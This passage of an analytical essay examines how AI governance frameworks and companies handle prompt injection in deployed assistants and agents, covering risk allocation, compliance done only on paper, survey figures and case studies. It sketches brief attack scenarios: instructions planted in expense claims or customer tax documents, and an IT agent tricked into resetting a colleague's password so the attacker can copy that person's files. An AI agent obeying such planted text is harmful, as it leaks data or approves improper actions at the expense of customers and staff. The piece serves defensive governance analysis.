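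Letting an organisation decide how much risk to accept makes sense when the organisation itself bears the risk. A bank may risk its own profits, within the limits its supervisor sets. But prompt injection mostly threatens other people's money and secrets, and the amount of risk a company is willing to accept is a poor guide to how much a therapist's clients should bear.

The usual way of scoring risks leaves out who bears the harm. IMDA treats risk as a function of how likely a harm is and how severe. A risk register with one column for likelihood and another for impact would give the invented bank the same score whether its losses fell on random customers or always on the same 40 people who never used the assistant, even though those 40 have the stronger complaint.

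No single limit on risk would suit every organisation, since a hospital that uses an assistant to spot emergencies can justify risks that a restaurant can't. That is a good reason for these texts not to set one number, but it doesn't justify leaving the people at risk out of the decision. A standard could require the organisation to record who bears the remaining risk, what they get in return, and whether anyone consulted them or someone who could speak for them.

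Some of the texts partly address this. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an assessment of effects on individuals and society, and the AI Act requires some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights. A bank could voluntarily assess its assistant in the same way, and would probably learn most from asking a few people who appear in customers' records but have never used the app.

### Whether security is only a technical matter

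In *AI hype as a cyber security risk*, Humphreys, Koay and colleagues (2024) argue that companies adopting generative AI have a moral duty to consider its security, and that debates in business ethics had largely missed this. They build on five principles, most of them familiar from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, justice, and being able to explain what a system does. Avoiding harm, for example, requires a company to consider what harm a technology could do, and how likely that harm is, before introducing it. The paper focuses more on poisoned models and leaked data than on planted instructions, but its argument applies equally well to planted instructions.

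The frameworks tend to keep security apart from other ethical questions. The OECD has one principle for security and others for fairness and accountability. The AI Act covers resistance to attack alongside accuracy, and the assessment of people's rights in a different article with a different scope. Companies often divide the work in the same way. The security team measures how often attacks succeed, and an ethics committee checks whether the assistant treats groups of customers differently. If a bank has closed its telephone line, perhaps nobody considers that customers who can't manage without help have to use the assistant and bear the risk of a false message, while confident customers can ignore the assistant.

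The separation has some merit. An engineer can test whether an assistant ever displays a link, but can't test in the same way whether a risk is fair. Filling a security standard with general remarks about justice would make it harder to apply without making systems safer. The separation becomes a problem only if nobody considers the results together. *AI Insights* makes security a task for lawyers, compliance officers and leaders as well as technical experts, which is the right approach provided that one of them has the authority to stop a launch.

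### Compliance on paper

An organisation can satisfy a framework with documents that don't change what it does. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes companies that point to an organisational chart when asked who oversees a system. It says a chart "is not an oversight control". Real evidence would include a named reviewer, what that person may decide, what makes them step in, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. Medium-sized companies often have a log-retention policy but can't show that it covers the AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

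Article 26 of the AI Act lets a bank meet its duty to monitor a high-risk system by following the governance rules in financial services law. This spares banks from doing the same work twice, and financial supervisors have more experience of inspecting banks than new AI authorities do. But general governance rules may not lead anyone to look for planted text, so a bank could comply with them and still miss problems that an AI specialist would notice immediately.

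Measuring safeguards is better than describing them. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's actions and how long they take to decide, since very few rejections or very quick decisions may mean that reviewers are approving everything. A reviewer whose agent rarely errs should also reject very little, so an organisation would still need to test its reviewers with planted errors.

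Critics also complain that these texts can't keep up with agents. NIST's main framework predates most agents, and the EU postponed its duties because the supporting standards were late. NIST has started to respond. MeriTalk reports that in January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked industry how it secures agents and measures their security, and warned that agents "may be susceptible to hijacking". Pillsbury's *NIST AI Agent Standards* (2026) describes a wider initiative, with a paper on how agents should identify themselves and listening sessions that include the financial sector. The law firm advises institutions to take part early, because voluntary standards can later influence what buyers and supervisors demand.

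That advice is sensible for banks, and it also shows that banks and software companies are likely to shape the standards. They have staff who can answer a technical consultation within a few weeks, but a bank's customers usually don't. Singapore revised its framework within four months using comments from companies, which kept it practical. That reliance on companies may also help explain why the framework has so much on managing agents and so little on what organisations owe to people who never chose to deal with an agent.

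### What surveys show about practice

Early surveys suggested that companies worried about the security of generative AI more than they acted on it. Humphreys and colleagues cite one from 2023 in which 53% of organisations saw cyber security as a risk, but only 38% were working to reduce it. In another, by IBM, 69% of executives said that innovation came before security. These figures predate most agents, so they don't show what companies do now.

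Later figures point to some improvement. In the World Economic Forum's annual survey of business and security leaders, produced with Accenture, the share who said their organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. However, a "process" could be a month of simulated attacks or a form that the supplier fills in, and leaders may have a higher opinion of their organisations' practices than their engineers do.

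IBM, which sells security products, based its 2025 report on the cost of data breaches on 600 organisations studied by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. Thirteen per cent had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% didn't know whether they had. Of those that had, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI, but that figure comes from fewer than 80 organisations. All 600 were in the study because they had suffered a data breach of some kind, so the 13% doesn't apply to businesses in general. Without knowing how many of the others also lacked access controls, we can't tell whether the missing controls made a difference.

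SailPoint, which sells software for controlling access, commissioned a survey of 353 IT professionals in 2025. Only 44% said that their organisation had policies for securing AI agents, and 23% said that agents had been tricked into revealing credentials. If these incidents were all attacks, it would be surprising that so few have been publicly confirmed. Many companies may not have disclosed them, or some respondents may have counted their own tests, which the question didn't distinguish from attacks.

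These questions are too broad to show how many organisations test their assistants with planted instructions or make one person accountable for each assistant. Official surveys could ask more precise questions than whether a company "secures" its AI. For example, they could ask whether anyone outside the development team has tried to hijack the assistant in the past year, and whether the company changed anything as a result.

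The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, examined 30 prominent agents. The developers of 25 disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Some of these companies surely test more than they publish, but an organisation choosing between agents can't use results it hasn't seen, so it often can't follow the advice to check a supplier's evidence.

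### What some organisations describe doing

The case studies in Singapore's framework give more detail than the surveys. But the companies describe their own work, and presumably only those with something good to report took part, so the examples show what is possible rather than what is typical.

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. The agent receives only reference codes for employees, not their salary figures or bank details. Before each monthly run, a human resources director sets the rates, expense limits and maximum total, and hardware outside the agent's control blocks anything beyond them. A sentence planted in an expense claim might still get a small improper claim approved, but it couldn't empty the company's account.

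Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, uses AI agents to read customers' tax papers and company reports and draft memos on where the customers' wealth came from. The agents can't start work on their own or make decisions, and staff check the drafts. The published account doesn't discuss the risk of instructions planted in the documents, although customers supply them and a few may have something to hide. Staff review guards against this only if reviewers check the memo against the original documents, because a manipulated agent could write a memo that looks sound.

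Stability Solutions, which builds record-keeping software, gives its 26 internal agents access to as much of the company's information as possible. Its public agent has a separate, selected set of data, and employees read outsiders' messages before the agent receives them. This is a strong but slow safeguard for the public agent. But outsiders' text can also reach an internal agent, for example in a forwarded email or a web page, and an attacker would much rather target an agent with access to far more information.

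Dayos, an automation company, replaced its own IT help system with an agent. It first scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether the mistake could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically check it. The agent doesn't handle security changes, and an engineer has to approve its repairs to connected systems. About 60% of requests, including password resets and requests for access, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits some of them. Dayos considers this safe because all of these actions are reversible, but their consequences may not be. Someone who tricked the agent into resetting a colleague's password could copy that person's files, and resetting the password again wouldn't undo the copying.
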